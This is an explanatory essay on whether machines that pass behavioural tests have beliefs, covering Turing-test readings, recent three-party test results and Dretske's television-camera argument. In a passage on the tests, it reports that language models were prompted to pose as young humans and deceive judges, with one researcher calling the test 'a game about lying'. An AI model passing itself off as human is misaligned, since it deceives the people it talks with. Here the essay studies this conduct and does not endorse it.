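# Whether machines that pass behavioural tests have beliefs, and the television-camera argument

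## What it means to say that a machine believes something

Whether a machine can have beliefs is a question in the philosophy of mind, which studies what thoughts, perceptions and feelings are and how they fit into a physical world. Much of the modern debate goes back to 1950, when the mathematician Alan Turing proposed what is now called the Turing test, which judges a machine by whether it can pass for a person in a typed conversation. In *The Philosophy of Language Models*, Millière and Buckner (2026) report that language models (neural networks that learn from huge quantities of text to predict what comes next) reliably pass short controlled versions of the test, and that every claim that these systems believe, reason or understand meets an equally forceful denial.

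Suppose a colour television camera and a chatbot with a lens attached are pointed at the same tomato. When someone asks the chatbot, a language model set up for conversation, about the tomato, it displays "the tomato is red". The camera displays no words, but the voltages in its circuit depend on the colour in front of it, and an engineer with a meter could use them to identify the colour as red. Many people would say that the chatbot has a belief about the tomato, or at least would not object if a friend said so, but hardly anyone would say the same of the camera. What would have to be true of either machine for it to have such a belief?

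A machine that prints a sentence may not believe it. The words "red tomatoes" on a crate are about tomatoes, but only because people use such words to tell each other what they think. Even among people, assertion and belief don't always go together, since actors assert things they don't believe and discreet people believe things they never assert. Vogt (2024), in *Do AIs have beliefs?*, recalls that in 1973 the philosopher Bernard Williams imagined a machine that produces assertions in answer to prompts but cannot be insincere. Williams allowed it only a lesser kind of state, a "B-state", because what humans assert need not match what they believe.

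### Intentional states and content

Philosophers use "belief" more broadly than most people do. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Belief* (2006) defines it as the attitude we have whenever we take something to be the case. A belief in this sense need not be religious or tentative. Someone who has put a coffee mug on the desk believes that there is a mug on the desk, and still believes it while thinking about something else.

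Beliefs, like desires, hopes and fears, are intentional states, which means they are about something. The term is misleading because it has little to do with intending to act; an intention is just one kind of intentional state. It derives from the Latin *tendere*, and suggests a mind aimed at its object as a bow is aimed at a target. Franz Brentano brought the idea into modern philosophy in 1874, and was puzzled that the object need not exist. Nobody can kiss a man who doesn't exist, but, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intentionality* points out, a person can love the fictional Anna Karenina.

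The content of a belief is what it represents as true. Different attitudes can have the same content. For example, a cook may believe that the tomato is red while the gardener hopes that it is.

*Are language models rational?* (2024) distinguishes beliefs from other states that represent the world by their standard of correctness, which is truth. A false belief is therefore defective. Suppose Nadia sees a man at a wedding and believes he is her cousin. If he is a stranger, her belief is false and she has made a mistake. If she had only wished that he were her cousin, she would be disappointed but not mistaken. So even someone who grants that a machine contains representations of the world can still ask whether any of them is a belief.

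Now suppose that Nadia is right about the man, and that last year, without her knowing, he married Susan. Nadia believes that this man is her cousin, but she does not believe that he is Susan's husband. Physical relations don't work this way. If Nadia bumps into her cousin, she bumps into Susan's husband, whether or not she knows about the marriage. The standard example in the literature has the same structure. Ava believes that Hesperus is shining but not that Phosphorus is, because she doesn't know that both names refer to the same planet.

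An accurate report of a belief, then, must identify both what the belief is about and how the believer represents it. This is a demanding requirement for a machine to meet. If the chatbot or the camera believes that the tomato is red, something about the machine must make that the content of its belief, rather than "the thing on the left is the colour of a fire engine", which may be just as true of the same object.

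### Belief without intelligence, understanding or experience

Arguments about machine minds often shift between belief and more demanding properties, such as intelligence. In *Psychologism and Behaviorism*, Ned Block notes that "intelligence" in debates about the Turing test means something like the possession of thought or reason, not how clever someone is compared with others. He finds it plausible that intelligence in this sense is a second-order property: to have it is to have beliefs, desires and so on that change in the right ways in response to one another and to the senses. On that account, nothing could be intelligent without beliefs, but a creature might have a few beliefs without being intelligent. People naturally say that a hunting cat believes there is a mouse behind the cupboard, without having any view about the cat's powers of reason. A proof that a machine is not intelligent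 could therefore leave open whether it has beliefs.

Understanding is harder to separate from belief. A small child can learn to say "Daddy is a doctor" with very little idea of what a doctor is. The philosopher Robert Stalnaker, borrowing the case from Daniel Dennett, thought that at some stage the child is best described as "half" believing it. If so, producing a sentence without understanding any of it is not enough to believe what it expresses. But this point concerns beliefs acquired through words. A cat understands no sentences and may still have beliefs, so showing that a program doesn't understand the words it prints would not by itself show that the program believes nothing.

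Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini (2025) observe in *AI Wellbeing* that, on most theories, belief has no necessary connection to conscious experience, such as what it feels like to see red or be in pain. They ask the reader to imagine an advanced alien species contacting humanity. We could plausibly know that the aliens had beliefs and desires while remaining unsure whether their biology produced any experience.

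In *Superficialism About Belief, and How We Will Decide That Robots "Believe"*, Eric Schwitzgebel counts dispositions to feel surprise, confidence or doubt as part of believing, so a being with no experience could be at best a borderline believer. Someone who argues that a machine believes nothing because it feels nothing needs a stronger premise of this kind, since a borderline believer is not a plain non-believer. On most theories, showing that a machine has beliefs would not establish whether it feels, either.

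### Behaviourism and functionalism

According to analytical behaviourism, a view associated above all with Gilbert Ryle, to believe that it is going to rain is to have certain tendencies to behave, such as taking an umbrella, bringing in the washing, and answering "yes" when asked whether rain is on the way. On this view, the belief is not a further state inside the person that causes the behaviour. The view is appealing because we judge what other people believe by their behaviour, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Behaviorism* describes the step from there to "believing consists in behaviour" as short and in some ways attractive. However, someone who enjoys singing in the rain may believe that it is going to rain and still leave the umbrella at home. The behaviourist can reply that only people who want to stay dry have the tendency to take an umbrella, but "want" is also a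 mental term, and explaining it by behaviour will bring in beliefs again. Block credits the objection to Roderick Chisholm and Peter Geach and counts it among the arguments that decisively refute behaviourist analyses of belief.

Functionalism still ties belief to behaviour, but it treats a belief as an inner state. A state is the belief that it is going to rain because of its functional role, the pattern of causes and effects it has within the whole system. Black clouds or a weather forecast typically cause it. Together with a desire to stay dry, it produces an intention to take the umbrella, and together with the belief that rain will spoil the picnic, it produces the belief that the picnic is off. This accounts for Gene, who has the same belief but a different desire. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Functionalism* (2004) traces early versions of the theory to computing, where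 the belief becomes a machine state that leads to taking the umbrella *if* the machine is also in the state of wanting to stay dry. What the state is made of doesn't matter, just as it doesn't matter whether a hard drive uses magnets or lasers, so a system made of silicon isn't ruled out from having beliefs. What happens between input and output does matter, so two systems could print exactly the same things even if only one of them has a state that plays the role of a belief.

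### Three claims about machines that pass

Someone who concludes from a machine's performance in conversation that it has beliefs may be making any of three claims.

1. The definition claim: passing a suitable behavioural test is what believing consists in.
2. The evidence claim: passing such a test is good evidence that the machine has beliefs.
3. The usefulness claim: talk of belief is a useful way to describe the machine and predict what it will do.

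The definition claim is by far the most ambitious. Block, writing about intelligence, shows that its crudest version has odd consequences. If being intelligent means passing the test, then the test is infallible by definition, and it makes no sense to wonder whether a machine that passed was really intelligent or whether one that failed was intelligent but performed badly that day. The same oddity arises if having beliefs is defined as passing the test. A softer version of the claim appeals to a standing disposition to pass instead of a single performance.

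Even a convinced behaviourist might not accept that passing a conversational test is enough for belief, because conversation is only part of behaviour. Schwitzgebel notes that if belief requires dispositions to act bodily in a shared world, a robot might have beliefs but a purely text-based model never could. In *Still "Talking About Large Language Models"*, Murray Shanahan (2024) illustrates what the text-only model lacks by pointing out that nobody can usefully ask it whether the pot is full of water.

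In every version, the definition claim rules out any *possible* machine that passes the behavioural tests but has no beliefs, much as the definition of a triangle rules out a four-sided one. One coherent counterexample therefore refutes it, even if the machine described does not exist and would be impractical to build. This is why philosophers in this debate spend so much time on imaginary devices.

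The evidence claim can survive the same counterexample. Smoke is good evidence of fire although theatres have smoke machines. In terms of probability, a pass is evidence of belief whenever

P(pass | beliefs) > P(pass | no beliefs),

and how good the evidence is depends on the ratio between the two. If, to make up some figures, nine in ten machines with beliefs would pass and only one in a hundred without them would, then a pass multiplies the odds of belief by ninety. A believer-free machine that passes in a thought experiment shows at most that the right-hand figure is above zero. To damage the evidence claim, a critic has to show that such machines make up a fair share of the things that actually pass.

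Behavioural evidence can also be unreliable for more ordinary reasons. Louise Antony, answering a reader's question alongside Lipton and Sprevak in *Are machines able to have knowledge?* (2006), pointed out that a radio-controlled doll could pass Turing's test and that a paralysed person would fail it. Antony advised looking at a machine's behaviour as a whole and asking what inner workings would best explain it. Millière and Buckner similarly say that a language model's success on a task is at best defeasible evidence of the competence it seems to display.

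*From cacophony to hierarchy* (2026) adds a worry specific to language models. An animal that shows signs of pain did not learn them by copying creatures in pain, whereas a language model behaves like a human because it was trained to imitate humans. The paper's worry is about consciousness, but it also applies to belief. Training by imitation may make a model likely to pass a behavioural test whether or not it has beliefs, which bears directly on the right-hand side of the inequality.

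The usefulness claim is the weakest. Shanahan finds it perfectly natural to tell a colleague that ChatGPT "thinks" they wrote some paper, but urges caution about taking the word in its full sense. Some philosophers have coined terms to mark this reservation. Schwitzgebel proposes "belief*", with an asterisk, for a state that has the behavioural side of belief, leaving open whether it involves experience, and David Chalmers, in *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, speaks of "quasi-beliefs". A counterexample to the definition claim does not undermine the usefulness claim. Similarly, saying that a country lies on the equator is informative even though the equator is not a physical line.

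The usefulness claim, taken by itself, now has experimental support. In *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, Smolin and Wilder (2026) gave language models sixteen differently worded prompts about each of several hundred cases. These included questions about how likely a patient was to have kidney disease, whether to order a test, and whether to take a bet on the result. The researchers inferred a single number per case from some of a model's answers and read it as a degree of belief. For the most capable models, this number predicted the other answers well. Smolin and Wilder acknowledge that a sceptic could accept all of this and still deny that the models believe anything. Concluding from this result that the models really have beliefs requires a further thesis, such as interpretationism, the view that a system has a belief if crediting it with that belief predicts its behaviour well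 enough.

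## What passing a conversation test shows

Turing introduced his test as a parlour game. A man and a woman sit out of sight while an interrogator types questions to both and tries to work out which is the woman. The woman tries to help the interrogator, and the man tries to mislead. Turing then supposed that a machine takes the man's place, and asked whether the interrogator would be wrong as often as before. In most later versions gender plays no part, and a machine and a person each try to convince a judge that they are the human.

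Turing wanted this question to replace "Can machines think?" Answering the old question by the ordinary meanings of "machine" and "think" would have meant settling it by opinion poll, which he considered absurd. Stevan Harnad, a cognitive scientist who annotated Turing's paper, remarks that counting how often judges are wrong is also a kind of poll.

The paper also contains two forecasts for around the year 2000. Turing expected computers to play so well that an average interrogator, after five minutes of questions, would have no more than a 70% chance of choosing correctly. He also expected that people would speak of machines thinking "without expecting to be contradicted". *Who are you?* (Wellyanto, Isa and colleagues, 2026) points out that the five minutes and the 70% belong to the forecast and not to the criterion for passing. The forecast is fairly easy to meet, since a machine only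 has to fool the judge three times in ten, and a program from the 1960s has come close.

Turing asked whether machines can think, not whether they have beliefs. But Block suggests that nothing can think without having beliefs. If he is right, a test that showed that a machine thinks would also show that it has beliefs.

### Jefferson's objection

In 1949 the neurosurgeon Geoffrey Jefferson argued that no machine would equal a brain until it could write a sonnet or a concerto because of thoughts and emotions it felt, and know that it had written it. The last condition matters more here, because most theories of belief don't require feeling, but knowing that one wrote a sonnet requires believing it. A machine could print a sonnet, and even print "I wrote that", without believing that it had written anything.

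Turing replied that Jefferson's standard would also leave us unsure whether other people think. Nobody can feel another person's thoughts, so by that standard the only way to know that a man thinks is to be that man. Instead of arguing about this endlessly, we follow what Turing called a polite convention that everyone thinks. He expected most people who agreed with Jefferson to abandon the argument rather than doubt that other people think.

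This is a good reply to anyone who demands certainty about machines but not about people. It doesn't show that conversation is enough evidence that a machine has beliefs. When Ava judges that Nadia has beliefs, she relies on more than what Nadia says. Nadia has the same kind of brain as Ava, grew up around people, has seen tomatoes, and learned the word "red" in much the same way. Ava knows nothing of this sort about a chatbot, and its training by imitation could explain its fluency even if it has no beliefs.

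Turing also described how an interrogator might question a machine that writes sonnets, as an examiner uses an oral exam to find out whether a student has learned something "parrot fashion". The interrogator suggests that "a spring day" would do as well as "a summer's day", and the machine answers that it wouldn't scan. The interrogator then proposes a winter's day, and the machine objects that nobody wants to be compared to one. Turing thought that even Jefferson would hesitate to dismiss answers like these.

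In *Has AI Succeeded?*, William Rapaport (2026) describes an exchange with the computer scientist Lance Fortnow. Fortnow had reported that ChatGPT said it used female pronouns in a translation about Vera T. Sós because Vera is a woman's name. Rapaport asked how Fortnow knew that this was the explanation and not just more word prediction, and Fortnow admitted some circularity. But people invent reasons too. Some split-brain patients, in whom surgeons have cut the connection between the hemispheres, explain their own odd behaviour fluently but wrongly, and nobody concludes that they have no beliefs. If ChatGPT invented its explanation, we have reason to distrust its reports about itself, but it could still have believed that Vera is a woman's name.

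### Three readings of the test

Most commentators have read Turing as a behaviourist about thinking. Proudfoot (2020), in *Rethinking Turing's test and the philosophical implications*, finds this reading as early as 1952, in the work of Turing's Manchester colleague Wolfe Mays. Applied to belief, this behaviourism is the definition claim, which holds that a machine that passes the test has beliefs and that there is nothing further to find out. Philosophers have attacked the claim with imaginary cases, such as a machine that looks up its replies in a table, and a room in which someone who knows no Chinese answers questions in Chinese by following rules.

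Proudfoot doubts that Turing was a behaviourist, because a behaviourist would simply have given the machine some tasks. Turing instead had the machine try to deceive an interrogator, added a human rival, and scored the interrogator's mistakes, which depend on the interrogator's gullibility as well as the machine's behaviour.

The philosopher James Moor, whom Proudfoot quotes, treated the test as a source of evidence. Moor's reason for believing that other people think was that their thinking is part of a theory that explains what they do. The theory postulates inner processes that handle information, and Moor saw no reason why we couldn't learn about a computer's thinking in the same way. Passing a rigorous test would then give "good inductive grounds" for saying that the machine thinks. Applied to belief, this is the evidence claim, that a pass makes it more probable that the machine has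 inner states with the right functional role. Someone who looked inside and found no such states would have to withdraw the conclusion.

Proudfoot is also unconvinced by this as an account of what Turing meant. In a 1952 radio discussion, the mathematician Max Newman said that under Turing's rules nobody may go behind the scenes and criticise the machine's method, and Turing agreed. This exchange bears only on Turing's view, and Moor's inference could be sound even if Turing never made it.

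Proudfoot's own reading starts from a 1948 paper in which Turing called intelligence an "emotional concept" and wrote that whether we regard something as intelligent depends as much on "our own state of mind and training" as on the thing itself. The paper also describes an early version of the game, in which a poor chess player faces either another poor player or someone working through a chess program with pencil and paper, and tries to tell which. Proudfoot says that, in modern terms, Turing thought of intelligence as response-dependent, as many philosophers think of colour. On a response-dependent theory of colour, something is red if and only if it looks red to normal people in normal conditions. On Proudfoot's version for machines, a computer is intelligent if it appears intelligent to an average interrogator in a game with no restriction on topics, but this is only a sufficient condition.

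Applied to belief, this would mean that a machine has beliefs if it strikes an average judge as having them in such a game, though a machine that failed might have beliefs too. It is hard to decide what counts as normal conditions. Turing observed that one man may consider an object intelligent while another, who has found out the rules of its behaviour, does not, so Proudfoot's average interrogator is not an expert on AI. With colour, we choose daylight as the normal condition because people can tell things apart in it. Ignorance of how a machine works seems more like dim light, which makes things harder to tell apart. Turing added that once we see cause and effect working themselves out in a brain, we regard the process as "unimaginative donkey-work", which seems true of our psychology. But if a surgeon traced the causes of Nadia's mistaken belief that the man at the wedding was her cousin,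 that would not stop her from having the belief.

The response-dependence reading also has trouble explaining what a machine believes. The judge chooses between two players. Even if that choice could make it true that a machine believes *something*, it could hardly settle whether the machine believes that the tomato is red.

### Language models in the imitation game

For decades no machine did well enough at the game to make these questions urgent. ELIZA, which Joseph Weizenbaum wrote in the 1960s, imitated a psychotherapist by matching patterns in what people typed and replying from templates. Users still read understanding into it, a tendency now known as the ELIZA effect. *Does GPT-4 pass the Turing test?* (2023) recounts that the Loebner Prize, an annual contest for conversational programs, ended in 2020 without anyone winning its grand prize. The language model GPT-4 did better in that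 study, but its results depended heavily on its instructions. Judges took it for a human in 50% of conversations with the best prompt and 6% with the worst.

Those judges talked to one partner at a time. Jones and Bergen went back to three players in *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test* (2025), so every judge compared a machine directly with a person. They gave the full account in *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test* (2026) and added a longer test.

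The participants were 126 undergraduates at UC San Diego and 158 people paid to take part online. Each person played eight games, four as the judge and four as the human competing against a machine. The judge saw both conversations on a split screen and had five minutes. Messages could be at most 300 characters long. Across roughly a thousand games, the median length was eight messages and 4.2 minutes.

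GPT-4.5 and LLaMa-3.1-405B were each tested with two prompts. The minimal prompt told the model that it was in a Turing test, instructed it to convince the judge that it was human, and included background such as recent news. The persona prompt also described a character to play, a young, introverted person who knows internet culture and uses slang. The baselines were GPT-4o, with the minimal prompt, and ELIZA. The table gives the share of games in which the judge picked the machine as the human. Guessing would produce 50%.

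| Machine | Undergraduates | Online participants | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5, persona | 69% | 76% | 73% |
| LLaMa-3.1-405B, persona | 45% | 65% | 56% |
| LLaMa-3.1-405B, minimal prompt | 26% | 47% | 38% |
| GPT-4.5, minimal prompt | 28% | 42% | 36% |
| ELIZA | 18% | 27% | 23% |
| GPT-4o, minimal prompt | 17% | 25% | 21% |

The judges usually identified ELIZA as a machine, so they weren't simply guessing. GPT-4.5 beat the real humans by a clear margin in both groups with the persona prompt, but it did not do significantly better than ELIZA in either group with the minimal prompt.

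*A Rigorous Turing Test* (2025) objects that a time limit may push human players into simpler strategies than they would otherwise use. Jones and Bergen's follow-up extended the games from five minutes to a fixed fifteen, with 205 new participants and a median of 22 messages per conversation. GPT-5 replaced GPT-4.5, which was no longer available. Even with the extra time, judges still picked GPT-5 as the human in 59% of games and LLaMa in 56%, compared with 17% for ELIZA. The drop from GPT-4.5's 73% to GPT-5's 59% could come from the extra time or from the change of model, and the experiment can't separate the two.

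Segersven and Henttonen (2026), in *Cultural Competence in Context*, expected the test to be harder for a model in Finland, because everyday spoken Finnish differs a good deal from the written language and models have had less Finnish text to learn from. They also let the model, ChatGPT 5.2, write its own persona prompt. In 36 games of 30 to 100 minutes, judges gave 17 right final verdicts and 16 wrong ones, and 3 judges were undecided. With so few games, the true success rate of those who decided might be anywhere from about a third to two thirds. The near-even split is therefore weaker evidence of chance performance than it looks, but the judges plainly didn't find the task easy.

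A machine that passes the test in text may still fail other versions of it. In the spoken test reported in *Human or Machine?* (2026), judges rated human speakers of English as human 87% of the time and machines as human 0% to 38% of the time, depending on the system. Segersven and Henttonen also recall a test among rock climbers, in which a language model used the right slang and got the facts right but couldn't talk convincingly about fear.

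### From a pass rate to a belief

A single verdict of "human" is weak evidence of belief. Participants judged ELIZA human in 23% of its games, and hardly anyone thinks that ELIZA believed anything. Even if a machine with beliefs would be judged human every time, one such verdict would multiply the odds of belief by only 100/23, or a little over four, by the odds calculation used earlier. The online participants judged ELIZA human 27% of the time, just short of the 30% that Turing forecast.

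A high pass rate over hundreds of games is better evidence of belief, because ELIZA can't produce one. But the serious rival to the belief hypothesis is now a network that has learned to imitate people without acquiring beliefs. To measure how often such a network would pass, a researcher would need language models that definitely lack beliefs, and whether any do is disputed. The experiments therefore leave that rate unknown, although it is the most important number for calculating how strongly passing supports belief.

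There is some reason to think that the pass rate measures something other than belief. The persona prompt, which included advice about slang and shyness, doubled GPT-4.5's success. It is hard to see how such advice could give beliefs to a system that had none, or why a system should lose its beliefs without it. Jones and Bergen defend the prompt by arguing that every machine needs instructions of some sort, and that a language model without any would fail for a trivial reason, such as saying that it is an AI. This seems right as a defence of the claim that these systems pass, but the example is awkward for anyone interested in belief, because the machine would fail by truthfully answering a question about itself.

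The judges were mostly not looking for beliefs, or even for intelligence. They made small talk in 61% of games and explored opinions, feelings, humour and experiences in half, while only 12% of games included questions testing knowledge or reasoning. The reason they gave most often for their verdicts was style of writing. Some of the most accurate verdicts relied on a player not knowing something that any AI would know. Several judges judged ELIZA to be human because it was sarcastic or rude, which they didn't expect of an AI. This is also a problem for Proudfoot's condition, because a player can win these games by appearing human without appearing particularly intelligent.

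In Finland, sixteen judges treated colloquial language as a sign of a human author in 23 of their assessments, and were right in two of them. Segersven and Henttonen give an example of the mistake in which the players were asked what advice they would give their ten-year-old selves. One reply recommended starting exercise early and buying Bitcoin at eighteen. The judge took the other to be human because it lacked a comma and used a word like "gonna".

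GPT-4.5 also did better than the humans. If the pass rate measured how far a player has beliefs, the machine would have them to a greater degree than the undergraduates it beat, which nobody would accept. Jones and Bergen explain the machine's result by saying that the test measures how well a player matches the judge's idea of a human, or departs from the judge's idea of an AI. They suspect that people might have equalled the machine if they too had been told to play an introverted nineteen-year-old. In UC San Diego's report, *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans*, Bergen says that the test is increasingly "measuring humanlikeness". Resembling believers is some evidence of having beliefs, but it is weaker evidence when somebody has tried to produce the resemblance.

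Even a machine with beliefs would not reliably express them in these conversations. If GPT-4.5 tells a judge that it is a student with an exam on Friday, it presumably doesn't believe that. Jones calls the test "a game about lying for the models". Lying means asserting what one believes to be false, so a machine can literally lie only if it has beliefs that differ from what it says. The performance of a machine without beliefs would be closer to a recording of an actor, and the same transcript fits either possibility.

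Wellyanto and colleagues gave a system ten years of one author's private messages and had it impersonate him to his friends and colleagues. Judges chose the system in 7 of 10 rounds against the author's real friends, who were also impersonating him, and in 7 of 20 rounds against the author himself. These numbers are too small to distinguish from chance. But suppose a better system succeeded every time, and then did the same when impersonating a friend who held the opposite opinions. It would defend both sets of opinions equally well, and its success would not show which, if either, it held.

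A short chat also samples little of a machine's behaviour. A belief affects inferences and actions unrelated to the conversation in which it was first expressed, and eight messages give few chances to check for that. Longer games don't necessarily help, since the Finnish ones took at least half an hour but averaged about five questions. Harnad thinks that a statistical result over short games was never a sensible goal, and that a machine should be indistinguishable from a person to anyone, for a lifetime. He also doubts that text alone is enough, since a pen-pal ought to be able to go outside and report whether the moon is visible tonight. Zhang, Pavarino and colleagues (2026), in *Turing-like tests for language and vision demonstrate a narrowing gap*, widened the sample in a different way, with 72,191 tests on six tasks that included captioning images and estimating colours. Those tests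 also compare a machine's output with a human's. Checking whether a machine's answers fit together as a single believer's would requires a different kind of experiment.

Passing the test still takes skill. Jones and Bergen point out that bad style can make a machine fail but good style isn't enough for it to pass, because it has to seem more human than at least half of the people it is compared with. Segersven and Henttonen likewise think that philosophers who speak of surface mimicry underestimate how much competence fluent conversation takes. Some process inside these systems keeps track of what the judge has said and works out what a particular sort of person would say next. Moor would look for the best explanation of that competence. The explanation may involve beliefs, but conversation scores alone aren't enough to identify it.

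### Rapaport's defence of Turing

Rapaport accepts most of these doubts but still thinks Turing was right. In his view, the test was about how people would react to a computer that seemed intelligent, not about what intelligence is. He compares the judge to one in a television cooking contest, whose verdict depends partly on whether he likes blue cheese. Millions of people now consult language models as they would a knowledgeable person, and each of them is in effect a judge in a Turing test, whether or not they realise it.

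Rapaport divides the judges in conversation tests into the credulous, who chat and are satisfied, and the incredulous, who probe for the abilities they think intelligence requires. He says language models have convinced the credulous judges but so far not the incredulous ones. Turing predicted that people would come to speak of machines thinking, and ordinary people now do. He also predicted a change in "general educated opinion", which Rapaport finds divided at best.

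Rapaport's main recommendation is to be sceptical of what chatbots print, as one should be of what people write. This is sensible advice, but it doesn't answer the question of whether machines have beliefs. Someone can decide how far to trust a machine's statement that the tomato is red by checking how often such statements are true, as they would check a thermometer's readings, without deciding whether the machine believes it.

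Rapaport's view on belief is hard to square with the rest of his essay. He writes that language models "lack anything that we could call a belief". He thinks an incredulous judge should require, among other things, that a machine remember what it was told, make plans, revise its beliefs and care about truth. He concedes that models may already do some of what he denies them, and by late 2026 models that work as software agents do make plans and carry them out. But he says that a model which appears to revise its beliefs isn't really doing so, because it has no belief-revision module. He also says that it lacks an explicit system for representing knowledge. Yet earlier he maintains that *how* a system passes is irrelevant, and that if "donkey work" meets every criterion, donkey work is sufficient.

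Whether a conversation test can show that a machine has beliefs depends on what it means to revise a belief. If it means changing one's answers in the right way when the evidence changes, a patient enough judge can test for it at a keyboard, and the lack of a special module is no objection. If it takes a particular kind of mechanism, no conversation, however long or hostile, can establish that a machine has beliefs, and someone will have to look inside the machine.

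## The television-camera argument

Engineers designed every stage of a television camera and know what each one does, so its workings are easy to inspect. They can find a signal that depends reliably on the colour of whatever is in front of the lens, yet hardly anyone thinks the camera believes anything. This seems to show that having such a signal isn't enough for having a belief. How much more the example shows depends on what the signal is and what the camera lacks.

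### How a camera encodes colour

Sensors behind the lens respond separately to red, green and blue light. They produce three voltages, R, G and B, which engineers describe on a scale from 0 (none of that light) to 1 (as much as the camera can register). From these the camera computes a brightness signal:

Y = 0.299R + 0.587G + 0.114B

The weights are unequal because green light looks brighter to people than the same amount of red or blue. A black-and-white television needs only Y. For a colour television, the camera also sends two differences, R−Y and B−Y, and the television calculates green from all three signals.

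For a patch of pure red, R is 1 and G and B are 0. So Y = 0.299, R−Y = 0.701 and B−Y = −0.299. The television adds Y back to each difference to get R = 1 and B = 0, then uses the brightness equation to get G = 0. The table shows the same calculation for some other patches, with made-up but plausible values for a real tomato.

| Patch | R, G, B | Y | R−Y | B−Y |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pure red | 1, 0, 0 | 0.299 | 0.701 | −0.299 |
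| Pure green | 0, 1, 0 | 0.587 | −0.587 | −0.587 |
| Pure blue | 0, 0, 1 | 0.114 | −0.114 | 0.886 |
| White | 1, 1, 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Tomato | 0.8, 0.2, 0.1 | 0.368 | 0.432 | −0.268 |

No single voltage stands for red. Halving the light on the tomato halves all three transmitted voltages but leaves their proportions unchanged. An engineer who knows the code can work out from those proportions that the tomato is red. The camera does not make this inference, because it is a transducer, a device that turns one kind of signal into another without classifying what it receives.

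### When a signal carries information

The philosopher Fred Dretske (1983), in *Précis of Knowledge and the Flow of Information*, defined what the engineer relies on here without mentioning the engineer. Tracks in the snow carry information about the animals in the woods, he thought, whether or not anyone can read them. His definition is:

A signal r carries the information that s is F if and only if the probability that s is F is 1 given r and what the receiver already knows (k), but less than 1 given k alone.

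Here s is the thing at the source, such as the tomato; F is a property, such as being red; and k is what the receiver already knows about the possibilities. Under the second condition, the signal doesn't add the information that the thing is red if the receiver already knows that it is.

Suppose a studio has only white lamps, and people put only pure red tomatoes and sheets of white paper in front of the camera. When the signal for pure red arrives, the probability that the object is red is 1. Before the signal arrived, the probability was lower, since the object might have been paper. The signal therefore carries the information that the object is red.

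Now suppose that a stagehand sometimes switches to a red lamp. The light that reaches the sensors depends on the lamp as well as the surface. White paper reflects all the light that falls on it, but under a red lamp there is only red light to reflect, so the paper gives R = 1 and G = B = 0, exactly like the tomato. If half the things are tomatoes and the red lamp is on a tenth of the time, then

P(red | signal) = 0.5 / (0.5 + 0.5 × 0.1) ≈ 0.91.

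This probability is high, but it isn't 1, so the signal no longer carries the information that the thing is red, even when the thing really is a tomato. It carries only the information that the thing is red *or* under a red lamp. For an engineer who can see which lamp is on, k includes the colour of the lamp, so when the white lamp is on, the same voltages again carry the information that the thing is red.

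People cope better with changes of lighting than cameras do. According to the Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *physicalism and objective colour*, one standard explanation is that our visual system compares the light from many objects at once. Many cameras make a similar but cruder correction. A camera with a better correction would carry information about surfaces in a wider range of conditions, but that wouldn't tempt anyone to say it had acquired beliefs.

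Dretske gave three reasons for requiring a probability of exactly 1. First, if 0.9 were enough, a signal could carry the information that a thing is red and the information that it is round, each with probability 0.91, but not the information that it is both, because the probability of both could be lower than 0.9. Second, copying would lose information. If a recording indicates the camera's signal with probability 0.91, and the signal indicates a red thing with probability 0.91, the recording might indicate a red thing with a probability of only about 0.83. Third, any lower threshold would be arbitrary and would separate information from knowledge. Someone who draws a ball from a bag of 94 red balls and 6 white ones without looking doesn't know that it is red, even though the probability that it is red is 0.94.

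A signal may never make anything that certain, since a wire in the camera could come loose or a prankster could tamper with it. Dretske replied that we work out these probabilities by taking some conditions as fixed, which he called channel conditions. If every logical possibility counted, no instrument would carry any information, just as no refrigerator would be empty if dust and air molecules counted as contents. The white lamps are a channel condition in the first studio, but in the second, a different lamp colour is a real possibility that the signal doesn't exclude. Dretske admitted that where we draw the line between channel conditions and real possibilities is somewhat arbitrary or pragmatic.

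### The argument

With this definition, we can reconstruct the argument in four steps, though not in any particular philosopher's words:

1. In a studio with only white lamps, the camera's signal carries the information that the tomato is red.
2. The camera does not believe that the tomato is red.
3. If carrying the information that something is so were enough for believing it, the camera would believe that the tomato is red.
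4. So carrying the information that something is so is not enough for believing it.

The reasoning is valid, and the definition and the description of the studio establish the first premise. The strictness of the definition also helps the argument, because if a signal that guarantees that the tomato is red isn't enough for a belief, one that only makes it likely won't be either.

The second premise is the one to question, though most people find it obvious. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini point out that some versions of interpretationism might imply that even a thermometer has beliefs, and someone who accepts that could say the same of a camera. In his half of *What Is Computational Psychology?* (Boden and Mellor, 1984), the philosopher D. H. Mellor warned against relying on what we find obvious here. He thought the retina had no beliefs, but he refused to use the fact that we don't normally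 credit retinas with beliefs as an argument, because we don't understand the mind well enough for that to prove much.

One of two better ways to support the conclusion is to draw out the consequences of the rival view. If carrying information were enough for belief, a footprint would believe that an animal had passed, and the light from a distant star would have beliefs about the star's chemistry. Each would also have a great many beliefs because, as Dretske notes, a signal that carries the information that something is square also carries the information that it is a rectangle, that it is not a circle, and that it is either a circle or a square. Even someone willing to attribute beliefs to cameras might not want to attribute so many to footprints.

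The other way uses people instead of machines. In his chapter of *Perception and Cognition* (1978), Dretske describes looking at an old American flag with 45 stars, which he at first took to have 48, or perhaps 50. He argues that his visual experience nevertheless contained the right number. Suppose the flag had left a faint after-image, and he had projected it onto a card with 45 dots. If he could see at once that every star enclosed a dot and no dot was left over, the after-image must have had exactly 45 stars, and so presumably did the experience that produced it. In that case his visual system carried the information that there were 45 stars while he believed there was a different number.

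Dretske made up the test with the dots, but he based it on real experiments. George Sperling and others showed people nine or more letters for a twentieth of a second. The participants could name only three or four, but which ones depended on a cue that came 150 milliseconds after the letters disappeared. Information about all the letters must still have been available at that point, because the cue could direct people to any of them. It is hard to say that they briefly believed something about every letter, since they couldn't report most of them. Of the two human cases, the flag is the clearer example of information without belief, because Dretske had a belief incompatible with the information.

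The argument's conclusion is therefore sound, even for someone who is unsure about cameras. But the argument doesn't show that the signal has nothing in common with a belief. Nadia can believe that a man is her cousin without believing that he is Susan's husband, and a signal can likewise carry the first piece of information without the second, provided no law of nature connects the two. Dretske considered this a trace of intentionality, and said that voltmeters, thermometers and radios have it too. He didn't conclude that these devices think. He asked what makes persons, "but not television sets", sources of meaning, and looked for the answer in how people process and use the information they receive.

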